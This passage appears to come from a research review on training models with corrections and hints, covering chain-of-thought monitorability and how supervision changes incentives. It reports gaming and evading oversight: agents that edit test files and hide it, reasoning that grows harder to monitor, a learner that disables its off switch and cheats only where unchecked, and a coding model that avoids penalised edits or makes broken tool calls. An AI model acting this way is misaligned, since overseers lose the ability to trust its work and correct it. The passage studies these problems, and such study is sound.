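3. The tutor checks the written solution five times, without seeing the trace. If it approves every time, the trace goes into the dataset.
4. Otherwise, the tutor counts the parts that the solution gets right. It also finds the last paragraph of the trace that did constructive work, and the software deletes everything after it.
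5. The tutor writes a hint about the first missing part and rewords it in the demonstrator's style. The demonstrator continues from the hint.

This repeats up to 15 times. Hints have five levels of strength, from naming the next goal to carrying out the missing step in full. The level falls if the solution gets more parts right than the best earlier one, and rises otherwise.

The demonstrator often ignored hints at first, or dismissed them with a word such as "Wait" or "But". For 200 tokens after each hint, the researchers therefore blocked a list of such words and prevented the demonstrator from ending its reasoning. Each hint also begins with a statement that the work isn't finished and a suggestion of something to verify. Most hints then include two to five questions.

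SPLICE cuts a trace where progress stopped, which may be before the first false statement or well after it. The student then trains on all the remaining text, including the text after the hint, which InT leaves out because training on it did harm. Apart from the hints, the demonstrator wrote the remaining text, so SPLICE, unlike InT, does not correct the student's own errors.

The demonstrator and tutor produced acceptable traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 768 of them without any hint. Mahdavi and colleagues trained five copies of the student on different sets of traces:

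| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score, of 7 | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator alone, including failures | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Demonstrator alone, successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, all accepted traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, also without excessive hinting | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

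The main comparison is between the first and fourth rows. SPLICE raised the mean proof score from 0.97 to 1.15, with higher scores on 33 of the 45 proof problems and lower scores on the other 12. It also doubled the number of nearly complete proofs. AIME accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.4%, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 6.9 points for the gain.

Most of the proofs were still poor, with about two-thirds of SPLICE attempts scoring below 1 out of 7. SPLICE's improvement in mean score is statistically clear over the first row but not over successful traces alone (0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23).

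The experiment also can't show that the hints themselves taught the student anything. SPLICE provides 2,009 completed solutions, while the demonstrator alone provides 768. The student might have learned as much from 2,009 completed solutions of the same quality without hints.

Three AI judges graded the proofs. On 90 test proofs, their average grade had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades. But a supervisor's approval is not always evidence of good reasoning. One judge repeatedly gave 7 out of 7 to write-ups that contained only copies of the problem, and explained the grade by describing a complete proof. The researchers added a rule to catch such cases.

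### What the student took from the tutor

The trained students began to write hints to themselves. With no tutor present, the student in the fourth row wrote passages resembling the tutor's hints in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts. Removing the traces with excessive hinting lowered these rates to 23.1% and 15.0%. Students trained without hints wrote no such passages, so the behavior must have come from the hints.

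Mahdavi and colleagues considered three explanations. The passages might be memorized text from the tutor, a mannerism with no effect, or a sign that the student had reached a point where it needed to choose a direction. To tell these apart, they measured how uncertain the student was about its next word in different parts of its traces. They counted tokens with an entropy above 2, which is about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely words:

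| Part of the trace | Uncertain tokens per 1,000, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| The student's own hints | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Up to three paragraphs after a hint | 17.3 | 35.0 |

Training made the student more certain in ordinary text but much less certain just after a hint. This fits the idea that a hint marks a difficult point, after which the student allows for more possible continuations. If hints were only a mannerism with no effect, the student's certainty after them should have followed the same pattern as in ordinary text.

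The evidence against memorization is less convincing. The trained student predicted the tutor's hints much less accurately than its own, with an average loss per token of 1.77 compared with about 0.06 (0.26 according to an appendix). But a model nearly always predicts its own writing better than someone else's. The tutor's hints also contain difficult mathematics, so their average loss could be high even if the student had memorized the stock phrases around it.

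The hints don't seem to improve the student's proofs much. Attempts with a hint scored 1.48 on average, and those without one scored 1.00, but most of this difference arises because the student tends to write hints on problems that are neither hopeless nor easy. Between attempts at the same problem, the advantage shrank to 0.16. For the student in the last row it was only 0.08, and attempts with hints did worse on 25 of the 45 problems.

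So the student seems to have learned where a tutor would step in and, to some extent, how a tutor would sound. It couldn't have learned to compare the work with a reference solution, which is what made the tutor useful. When the student gives itself hints, nothing guarantees that they are good. Of the four possibilities, this falls somewhere between a habit of checking and the look of approved reasoning. Masking the hints during training would help to tell which, but Mahdavi and colleagues haven't run that test.

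Training on hints may also make it harder for the student to stop. The researchers had to cut off 43% of this student's proof attempts because they didn't end on their own, compared with 12% for the student in the first row. Most of these attempts had become repetitive. Every hint contains a claim that the work isn't finished, and a student that copies this may have trouble stopping. Removing the traces with excessive hinting helped. But the student trained only on unaided successes had seen no hints and failed to stop about as often, so hints can't be the whole explanation.

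### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Correcting a model's written reasoning assumes that the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. A large model may recall that 17 × 24 is 408 as soon as it reads the question, and then write lines of working that play no part in the answer. A supervisor who corrects one of those lines improves the explanation without changing how the model gets the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer.

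One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change a line and see whether the answer changes. If someone replaces 17 × 4 = 68 with 17 × 4 = 58 and the model still answers 408, it either wasn't using the line or silently corrected it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers shortened traces, paraphrased them or added mistakes. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model.

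Another test is to put a clue to the answer in the question and see whether the model mentions using it. According to research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mention such clues less than 20% of the time when they use them. A trace can therefore leave out the real reason for an answer, though it may still be useful.

How faithful a model's reasoning is seems to depend a lot on the difficulty of the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the trace's influence on the answer depends more on how much computation the problem requires and how the model was trained than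 on the model's size.

This is fairly reassuring for corrections in mathematics, since developers use them on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. Success rose 22-fold when InT's corrections replaced wrong steps, which is direct evidence that the text at that point affected what came next. The objection is more serious for easy problems, and for decisions that a model could make without writing anything down, such as whether to cheat on a test.

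It may also become more serious over time, because a supervisor can correct only the steps that a model writes down, and newer models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far better than looking only at its actions and outputs, and in March 2026 OpenAI still described this reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But in September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. In the company's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

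OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, both of which InT uses, can each increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. This finding isn't specific to corrected traces, but it is a reason to measure that control before and after training on them.

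### When training penalizes what a model writes

Suppose a programming agent writes, "These tests are hard to pass, so I'll edit the test file," and then does so. Developers could lower its reward whenever it writes something like this. The agent can then avoid the penalty by fixing the program, or by editing the test file without mentioning it. Many researchers now advise against rewarding or penalizing reasoning traces for this reason. Baker and colleagues studied the problem in 2025.

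While training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI accidentally let some of the AI graders that set the rewards see the models' reasoning traces. It found no clear reduction in how well the traces could be monitored, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough training pressure on the traces would make them harder to monitor, and its policy is still to avoid grading them.

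Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but describes how harm could have gone unnoticed. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected graders score, and gets a lower reward each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so this would happen about 15 times per million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Because training runs are so large, even that might teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. General measures of monitorability would stay the same, since nothing else in the traces would have changed. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3%.

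Some risk remains even without direct penalties. Redwood Research points out that training on outputs alone can also change the reasoning, and that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits of concealment. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its traces omit the shortcuts it takes.

The damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (December 2026), Bakker and Anwar described a further stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

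### Is it safer to replace a step than to penalize it?

A supervisor could instead replace the agent's sentence about editing the test file with "I'll find out why the function fails." Fine-tuning on this correction makes the new sentence more likely and the old one less likely. Whether it also makes cheating less likely depends on whether the old sentence was part of what led the agent to cheat.

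Suppose the agent edits the test file in 10 of 100 attempts and admits it in its written plan every time. After training on the replacement, it writes the admission in only 1 attempt. If the plan was guiding its actions, it may now edit the test file only once. Otherwise, it may still do so 10 times, and someone reading the traces would catch 1 case instead of 10. The traces could look equally good either way, so developers would have to check what the agent does to the files.

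Replacement does have an advantage over penalties. Reinforcement learning with a penalty tries many variations and strengthens whichever ones avoid the penalty, including successful concealment. Fine-tuning on a correction strengthens one text, which a supervisor has chosen and can inspect. If the correction leads to honest work, the model also gets an example of what to do instead. But much of this advantage disappears if developers feed the corrections directly into reinforcement learning, or keep collecting new ones until the supervisor finds nothing to correct. In the second case, training would gradually remove the bad steps that the supervisor can see and leave the rest.

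Replacement could also be worse than a penalty in one respect, because it shows the model an innocent-looking way to write its reasoning that the model would otherwise have to find itself. A reader commenting on the Redwood review raised a similar concern that fine-tuning on traces in general might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces can produce text in the style of reasoning while causing large changes in other behavior, such as when the model refuses a request.

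The corrections are not entirely faithful either. SPLICE's tutor takes its ideas from a reference solution, but it is told not to mention the solution and rewrites each hint to sound like the demonstrator's own thought. InT's corrections are also written in the student's voice. The student therefore trains on text that presents borrowed ideas as original, much like the models that use a clue without mentioning it. This may be harmless in mathematics, where an argument can be checked regardless of its source. It would matter more if the model learned to give plausible reasons for decisions it had made on other grounds.

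No published experiment seems to directly compare replacing a bad step with penalizing it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of self-distillation, but only as ways to make reasoning easier to monitor. A direct test would start with an agent that sometimes cheats and admits it. Researchers could train one copy by penalizing the admissions and another by replacing them, then count how often each copy cheats and how often it admits to cheating.

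Until someone runs such a test, developers could limit corrections to mistakes about the task, such as 17 × 4 = 58. Correcting an arithmetic error is unlikely to teach the model to hide its reasoning. Developers could leave sentences that reveal a bad intention uncorrected, because those are more useful to a supervisor as warnings.

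## Can training reward a model for being corrected?

Replacing or penalizing a step changes what a model writes. If a supervisor intervenes while the model is still working, the correction can also change what the model gains by making mistakes. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when its program passes the tests, and a person fixes its mistakes as it works. Some of the reward then depends on the person's help. The agent could learn to provoke corrections because they help it succeed, or to avoid them if they reduce its reward. It could also learn as if nobody were there. The outcome depends partly on the training algorithm and partly on what the developers reward.

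### When the supervisor replaces an action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, set out a decision problem for this case. Ordinarily, a learner's policy π gives each action a in situation s a probability π(a | s), and the action that the learner chooses takes place. Langlois and Everitt add a function:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the learner's policy is π

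Without a supervisor, this is the same as π(a | s). If a supervisor always changes 17 × 4 = 58 to 68, the probability of 58 is zero no matter how often the model chooses it. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the model would behave in other situations.

They compared four learning algorithms. Three of them keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. The estimate counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount γ (a number below 1) for each step of delay. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target:

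- Q-learning: reward + γ × Q(next situation, the best next action)
- Virtual Sarsa: reward + γ × Q(next situation, an action drawn from the learner's policy)
- Empirical Sarsa: reward + γ × Q(next situation, the action that takes place)

The other algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and moves toward the ones that get the most reward. It doesn't estimate the value of single steps.

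Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor because their targets use the action the learner would choose next, even if the supervisor will replace it. Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough experience of every situation and action, both algorithms learn the policy that would be best if the supervisor never replaced an action. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later replacements but not for the replacement of the current action. The evolution strategy accounts for both.

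In one test, the learner had to cross a grid to reach a goal. A supervisor could stop it on the way unless it first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to go to the button, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

Another test is closer to the problem of supervising an AI system. The learner chooses between a real task and a simulated one, with a 10% chance of getting the task it didn't choose. It can complete either task properly or cheat. Proper work earns 2 on the real task and 0 in simulation, while cheating earns 3 and 1. Before the learner acts on the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which earns −3. These are the policies that the algorithms learned, with the average rewards that follow from these numbers:

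| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | On the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works properly | Cheats | 2.7 |
| (Intended behavior) | Real | Works properly | Works properly | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy earned the most by learning to behave well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably preferable, because their cheating shows the supervisor that the rewards are wrong.

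A learner doesn't always benefit from ignoring changes to its actions. In a third test, the learner could get a small reward by drinking whisky, but the whisky made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the two algorithms that had disabled the off switch avoided it.

### What happens if a correction earns a bonus?

A developer might reward corrected actions to get the learner to try them. *Q-OIL* does this for robots, because the human corrections in its data were too unreliable to copy strictly. The robot gets a reward for finishing its task and a bonus for each action that a person takes during an intervention. But the bonus can make the preceding mistake look valuable.

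Suppose the discount is 0.9 and success is worth 1. A good action leads to success two steps later. A mistake leads to a correction one step later, with a bonus of 1, and to success after three steps. Their values are:

good action: 0.9² = 0.81

mistake, with the bonus: 0.9 × 1 + 0.9³ = 1.629

mistake, without the bonus: 0.9³ = 0.729

With the bonus, the mistake is worth twice as much as the good action, and any bonus above 0.09 makes the mistake the better choice. If the correction returns the robot to where it started, the robot can repeat the cycle forever. That earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, so the robot would earn the most by never finishing the task.

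The remedy in *Q-OIL* is to keep two value estimates with these targets:

task estimate: task reward + γ × task estimate of the next step

optimistic estimate: task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate of the next step

The robot learns to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate. In the example, this estimate is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for the corrected action, so the robot has a strong incentive to try it. But the mistake gets no bonus, and its target uses the task estimate of what comes next, which excludes the bonus. The mistake's value is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.81 for the good action.

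The researchers tested this on three simulated tasks, with a program standing in for the human supervisor. They varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With two estimates, the robot's success rate was stable over the whole range, but with a single estimate it fell as the bonus grew. They also had a learner find its way across a 20-by-20 grid with help from an imperfect expert. With a single estimate, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck instead of reaching the goal.

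The bonus should also matter less as the robot improves, because the robot earns it only when a person acts. If a person has taken some action 10 times and the robot later takes it 90 times alone, a bonus of 0.5 averages only 0.05 over all 100 times.

Some of the bonus can still spread, because the robot's value estimates come from a neural network, which tends to give similar values to similar situations and actions. The researchers regard this as useful because it encourages the robot to explore near the corrections. But a mistake that closely resembles its correction could gain value too.

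Even without a bonus, a correction can make a mistake look better by rescuing the attempt. The task estimate in *Q-OIL* gives some protection against this because, like Virtual Sarsa, it values the next situation by what the robot's own policy would do there, not by what the person did. The 0.729 in the example therefore applies only if the robot has learned to recover by itself. If only a person could recover from the mistake, its value should be lower. This follows from Langlois and Everitt's reasoning, though neither paper tests it on a robot.

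If the bonus had taught robots to seek help, people should have had to intervene more. In two tests with two-armed robots, they intervened less. The comparison method also copied corrections and learned from the task reward, but paid no bonus:

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Time under human control without bonus | Time under human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
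| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

These tests are small, with 30 trials of the backpack task and 10 of the pouring task, and people decided when to step in. They are still some evidence that a bonus for corrections need not teach a robot to seek more of them, as long as training can't credit the bonus to the mistake.

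### What happens if a correction costs something?

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and treats an intervention as a penalty. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the action just before an intervention and 0 for every other action, so there is no reward for completing the task.

The argument for this design is that people can often recognize a mistake without knowing the best way to fix it. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car trained to copy the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. Penalizing the car for the intervention instead gives it an incentive to avoid such situations altogether.

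The design can therefore work with poor supervisors. In a simulated hopping task, Luo and colleagues used an expert that scored about 15% as high as a good policy. A learner trained with HG-DAgger on this expert's corrections scored 25%, while one trained to avoid interventions scored 108%. A real robot with a human supervisor learned to insert a peg in every trial after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of trials.

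The results depend heavily on when the supervisor intervenes. In a task where a robotic hand had to rotate a pen, the average success rate was 78% when interventions tended to follow bad actions, and 35% when they came at random.

In the earlier example, a mistake that the supervisor corrects now earns −1, while the good action and an unnoticed mistake both earn 0. A learner could therefore avoid the penalty by working where the supervisor can't see, or by making its mistakes harder to recognize. This is an inference from the reward, and Luo and colleagues don't report that their robots did it. Q-learning tends to ignore the supervisor, but that wouldn't prevent this behavior, because here the intervention affects the reward as well as the action.

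Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) demonstrated a simpler form of avoidance in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. A simulated spacecraft had to land, and a supervising program stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. The version trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, where it might be stopped. It received almost no penalties, but it didn't land. This isn't evidence of concealment, because the spacecraft didn't disguise what it was doing.

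Their explanation is that there are usually many policies that avoid being stopped, and most of them don't do the task. Only the expert's policy avoids all interventions if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, but if the supervisor prevents only one kind of crash, almost any policy that avoids that crash also avoids intervention. Late interventions also give less information, because it is harder to tell which action caused them. When the supervisor waited 32 steps before stopping the spacecraft, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%.

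Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to start from a policy that already knows something about the task and make it costly to depart from it:

reward = −(1 if the supervisor intervenes) + ω × log π₀(action | situation)

π₀ is the starting policy, which in their experiments had learned from demonstrations, and ω sets how much it counts. A spacecraft trained this way landed 99% of the time, even with the 32-step delay. The remedy depends on a useful starting policy. When the researchers used one that had learned only to avoid interventions, further training barely changed its success rate.

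They also found that a penalty can arise by accident. They set the reward for an intervention to zero but treated the intervention as the end of the task, after which the learner could earn nothing more. The learner still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. To prevent this, the training target has to include the reward the learner could have expected if it had been allowed to continue.

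### Which ways of training language models have this problem?

InT avoids these incentives because it uses corrections only in supervised fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning that Yang and colleagues run afterward, the model works alone, so it can't get help by making a mistake. A model could still learn to depend on its supervisor in other ways, such as by needing hints, but InT doesn't directly reward it for being corrected.

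Training can reward a model for being corrected when a person helps it during an attempt that is scored for reward. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in half of its attempts at a task, and a person corrects every one. The attempts without a mistake succeed 80% of the time. The corrected attempts succeed 95% of the time, because the person also points the agent to the right file. The average reward is 0.875, so the corrected attempts have an average advantage of 0.95 − 0.875 = +0.075, and the others −0.075. If the mistake stays in the text that the developers train on, training makes the mistake more likely.

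If the person fixed only the mistake, both kinds of attempt might succeed 80% of the time. Neither would have an advantage on average, so training would not discourage the mistake.

The developers could subtract a charge from the reward for each correction. Say that a mistake nobody notices leads to success 60% of the time. The average rewards would be:

| Attempt | No charge | Charge of 0.25 | Charge of 0.5 |
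|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistake, corrected | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mistake, unnoticed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If being corrected carries no penalty, it is the agent's best outcome. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent that has made a mistake does better if nobody notices it. Only penalties between 0.15 and 0.35 make avoiding the mistake the best outcome and having it corrected the second best. Real developers wouldn't know these success rates exactly, and the rates would change as the agent learned. No penalty, however large, would work if the reward function scored the mistake as a success. An agent that secretly edits the tests so that its program passes could get a reward close to 1, more than it would get for honest work.

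Another option is to cut the mistake out of the rewarded text. *MInTRL* and *Rollout-Time Intervention* both do this, so when an attempt succeeds after a correction, the wrong step isn't rewarded. The reward still goes to the earlier steps, which could include a bad choice of method that led to the mistake.

Langlois and Everitt's results don't establish how language models would respond. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning for language models is a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of the model's choices. Langlois and Everitt included one such algorithm, REINFORCE, in an extra experiment with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly carried out the actions to which the policy gave a low probability, so an algorithm could earn more by preferring the worst action. The evolution strategy learned to do this and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE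 earned −0.54, slightly less than the algorithms that ignored the environment's changes to their actions, and learned a different policy from all of them. Langlois and Everitt left describing its behavior exactly to later work.

### A coding agent that learned to ask questions

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, trains its Composer coding model partly on live users' responses. According to daily.dev, the company turned these responses into rewards and released a new version of the model every five hours.

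Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

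Composer's questions avoided penalties and also got help from users, since each one passed a decision back to the user. The questions came before any mistake, so this differs slightly from learning to provoke corrections. The evidence is a company's account of a live product, not a controlled experiment, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in edits.

Composer also learned to make broken tool calls on difficult tasks. AI Beat (2026) explains that the developers had been removing these failures from the training data, so the model could avoid a likely penalty by making a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. The same could happen with corrections if developers discard every attempt in which a supervisor stepped in, because the model would not be penalized for the mistakes that led to those interventions.

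Penalizing a model for cheating sometimes reduces the cheating instead of teaching the model to hide it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalized a 7-billion-parameter model whenever they caught it cheating on programming tasks. With larger penalties, its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of tasks it hadn't trained on, and from 14% to 3% on another. But the method required knowing whether the model was really cheating, which a human supervisor often won't know. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), earlier work found that training with penalties can lead a model either to behave honestly or to try to mislead the monitor.

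A later version of Composer is trained on corrections without being rewarded for them. *Cursor Composer 2.5*, by pueding, describes how developers insert a short hint at one point in a long attempt to show the model what to do there. The hint changes the probabilities of what the model would write next, and the developers train the model to match the changed probabilities. The hint adds nothing to the reward for the attempt, so the model has no direct incentive to make the mistake that prompted the hint.

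## Does the model still perform when the corrections stop?

A model can come to depend on help even if training never rewards it for getting help. Suppose developers put the hint "7 × 4 is 28, so carry the 2" before the problem 17 × 24 and train the model on the attempts that succeed. All of those attempts included the hint, so the model may get better at using hints, which it won't have once people use it, without getting better at multiplication.

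### How much does a success depend on the hint?

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this dependence by comparing how likely the model is to write the same attempt with and without the hint:

ρ = log π(attempt | problem, hint) − log π(attempt | problem)

They average ρ over the correct attempts the model makes with the hint, and call the result hint reliance. If it is 0, the model is about as likely to write those attempts without the hint. If it is 2, the hint makes them about seven times as likely.

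Hint reliance sets a minimum for how often the model succeeds alone. Let p_h be its success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. Then:

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

The probability of a particular correct attempt is the success rate times that attempt's share of the successes. The log-ratio is therefore the sum of log(p_h / p) and a term D, which measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct attempts. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so dropping it gives the bound.

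If the model succeeds 50% of the time with the hint and ρ is 0.7, it must succeed at least 25% of the time without it. If ρ is 2, the minimum is 7%.

A low minimum doesn't prove that the model needs the hint. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, the hint suggests calculating 17 × 25 − 17, and the model gets the right answer that way in half of its attempts. Without the hint, it almost never uses that method, but it gets the right answer just as often by splitting 24 into 20 + 4. ρ is then high even though removing the hint doesn't make the model less accurate.

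When the model almost never solves a problem, a very useful hint for that problem also can't have low reliance. If a hint raises success from 1% to 50%, ρ must be at least log 50, or about 3.9. The bound describes the model at the time of measurement, so it doesn't predict what the model can do after more training.

### Training against reliance

Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints with low reliance. When the solver fails a problem eight times, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver tries the problem eight times with each hint. The hint writer's reward is:

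reward = chance of mixed results × exp(−r / 0.3)

Results are mixed when a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures, which outcome-reward reinforcement learning requires. The hint reliance per token is r. The solver then trains on its attempts with the best hint.

These are the solvers' average scores without hints, on six mathematics tests and two tests of other subjects:

| Training | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, other | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other |
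|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Hints, penalty for reliance | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The penalty added 0.8 to 1.8 points. Reliance rose steadily during training without the penalty but stayed low with it. The improvement on other subjects is encouraging because the solvers had trained only on mathematics.

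However, the bound uses reliance summed over the whole attempt, while the penalty uses the average per token. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens gives a ρ of 10. If the success rate with the hint is 50%, the guaranteed minimum without it is about 1 in 44,000, yet the penalty reduces the hint writer's reward by only 3%. The penalty seems to work as a rule of thumb, but the bound doesn't explain why.

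The penalty also made the hints shorter and less detailed. For one geometry problem, the hint writer with the penalty suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the solver succeeded 13% of the time. Without the penalty, the hint writer set up the coordinates and equations, and the solver succeeded 38% of the time.

A short hint can still give away too much. Another hint written under the penalty suggested that the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid was "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25. A leaked number like this may change only a few tokens in a long attempt, so the average per token can stay low.

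### Rationing and fading hints

Developers often use hints for problems a model always fails. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on 4,500 problems it had never solved during earlier training. Without hints, its test scores eventually fell, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. With hints the model wrote from reference solutions, its scores rose steadily.

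Too many hints can slow later learning. When *Teach to Learn* (2026) gave a model several hints for each failed problem, its accuracy without hints rose quickly and then declined. With one hint per problem, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising. The training changes that improved hinted attempts were often nearly unrelated to those that improved unaided attempts, so getting better with hints didn't ensure that the model got better without them.

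In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case. They gave a model the opening of another model's solution as a hint in only some attempts, then compared all the attempts together as one group. The reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unaided attempts collapsed, and the model eventually lost the ability to reason without hints.

Suppose three of four hinted attempts succeed, but only one of four unaided attempts does. Three of the four successes that training reinforces then begin with work the model didn't do itself. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues give more weight to successes that were harder to get. Here, the unaided success would count twice as much as before, and each hinted success two-thirds as much. They also give longer hints for problems that the model fails more often.

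With these changes, the two models averaged 50.3 and 58.6 on tests that combined images and text, compared with 48.0 and 56.5 for reinforcement learning without hints. Three earlier hint methods scored below reinforcement learning without hints on both models, so adding hints can easily lower scores.

Researchers have tried several ways to withdraw hints:

- Liao and colleagues give a hint only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and make it stronger until an attempt succeeds. Average scores for three models were 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than without hints.
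- Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, reveal another piece of the reference solution when all attempts fail and take a piece away when any attempt succeeds. With eight attempts per problem, the hint starts to shrink, on average, once the model can solve the problem about one time in twelve.
- *Teach to Learn* gives hinted attempts less weight as fewer problems produce only failures. It beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 4.3 points on three models.
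- *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) withdraws hints on a fixed schedule. This is simpler because adapting to each problem would require testing the model continually.

Each team tested its own method against others, and the teams used different models and data, so these results don't establish which way of fading hints is best.

The researchers also disagree about whether to keep the hint in the model's input during training. Phan and colleagues remove it and train on π(attempt | problem), because they expect training on π(attempt | problem, hint) to teach the model to rely on the hint. Liao and colleagues keep it, because without it the reinforcement learning update no longer matches how the model produced the attempt, which makes training less stable.

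Phan and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by using reinforcement learning only on unaided attempts. They use supervised fine-tuning on hinted attempts, but only those that earn a higher reward than every unaided attempt at the same problem. InT is similar in that the reference solution never appears in the text the model trains on.

### Who wrote the previous line?

When a model writes an attempt with the help of a hint, and the hint is then removed from the input, the attempt can still contain knowledge that the model could not have gotten by itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how training on such text can mislead a model.

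One of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that has learned from this expert can reasonably treat the expert's choices as evidence about which machine is best.

The problem arises when the model makes the choices itself. Suppose it picks machine 3 at random. If it treats this choice as the expert's, its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the estimate falls only to 33%, so the model is more confident in machine 3 than it was before playing. A model that used only the result would lower its estimate from 20% to 8%. In one simulation, a model that treated its own choices as the expert's played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds,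 although machine 1 was best.

A tutor with a reference solution is like the expert who knows the best machine. Suppose the tutor's suggestions lead to a proof 90% of the time and the student's own lead to one 30% of the time. If the training text presents both in the student's voice, the student may follow its own bad idea as confidently as it would follow the tutor's. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the text doesn't show which ideas came from someone who knew the answer.

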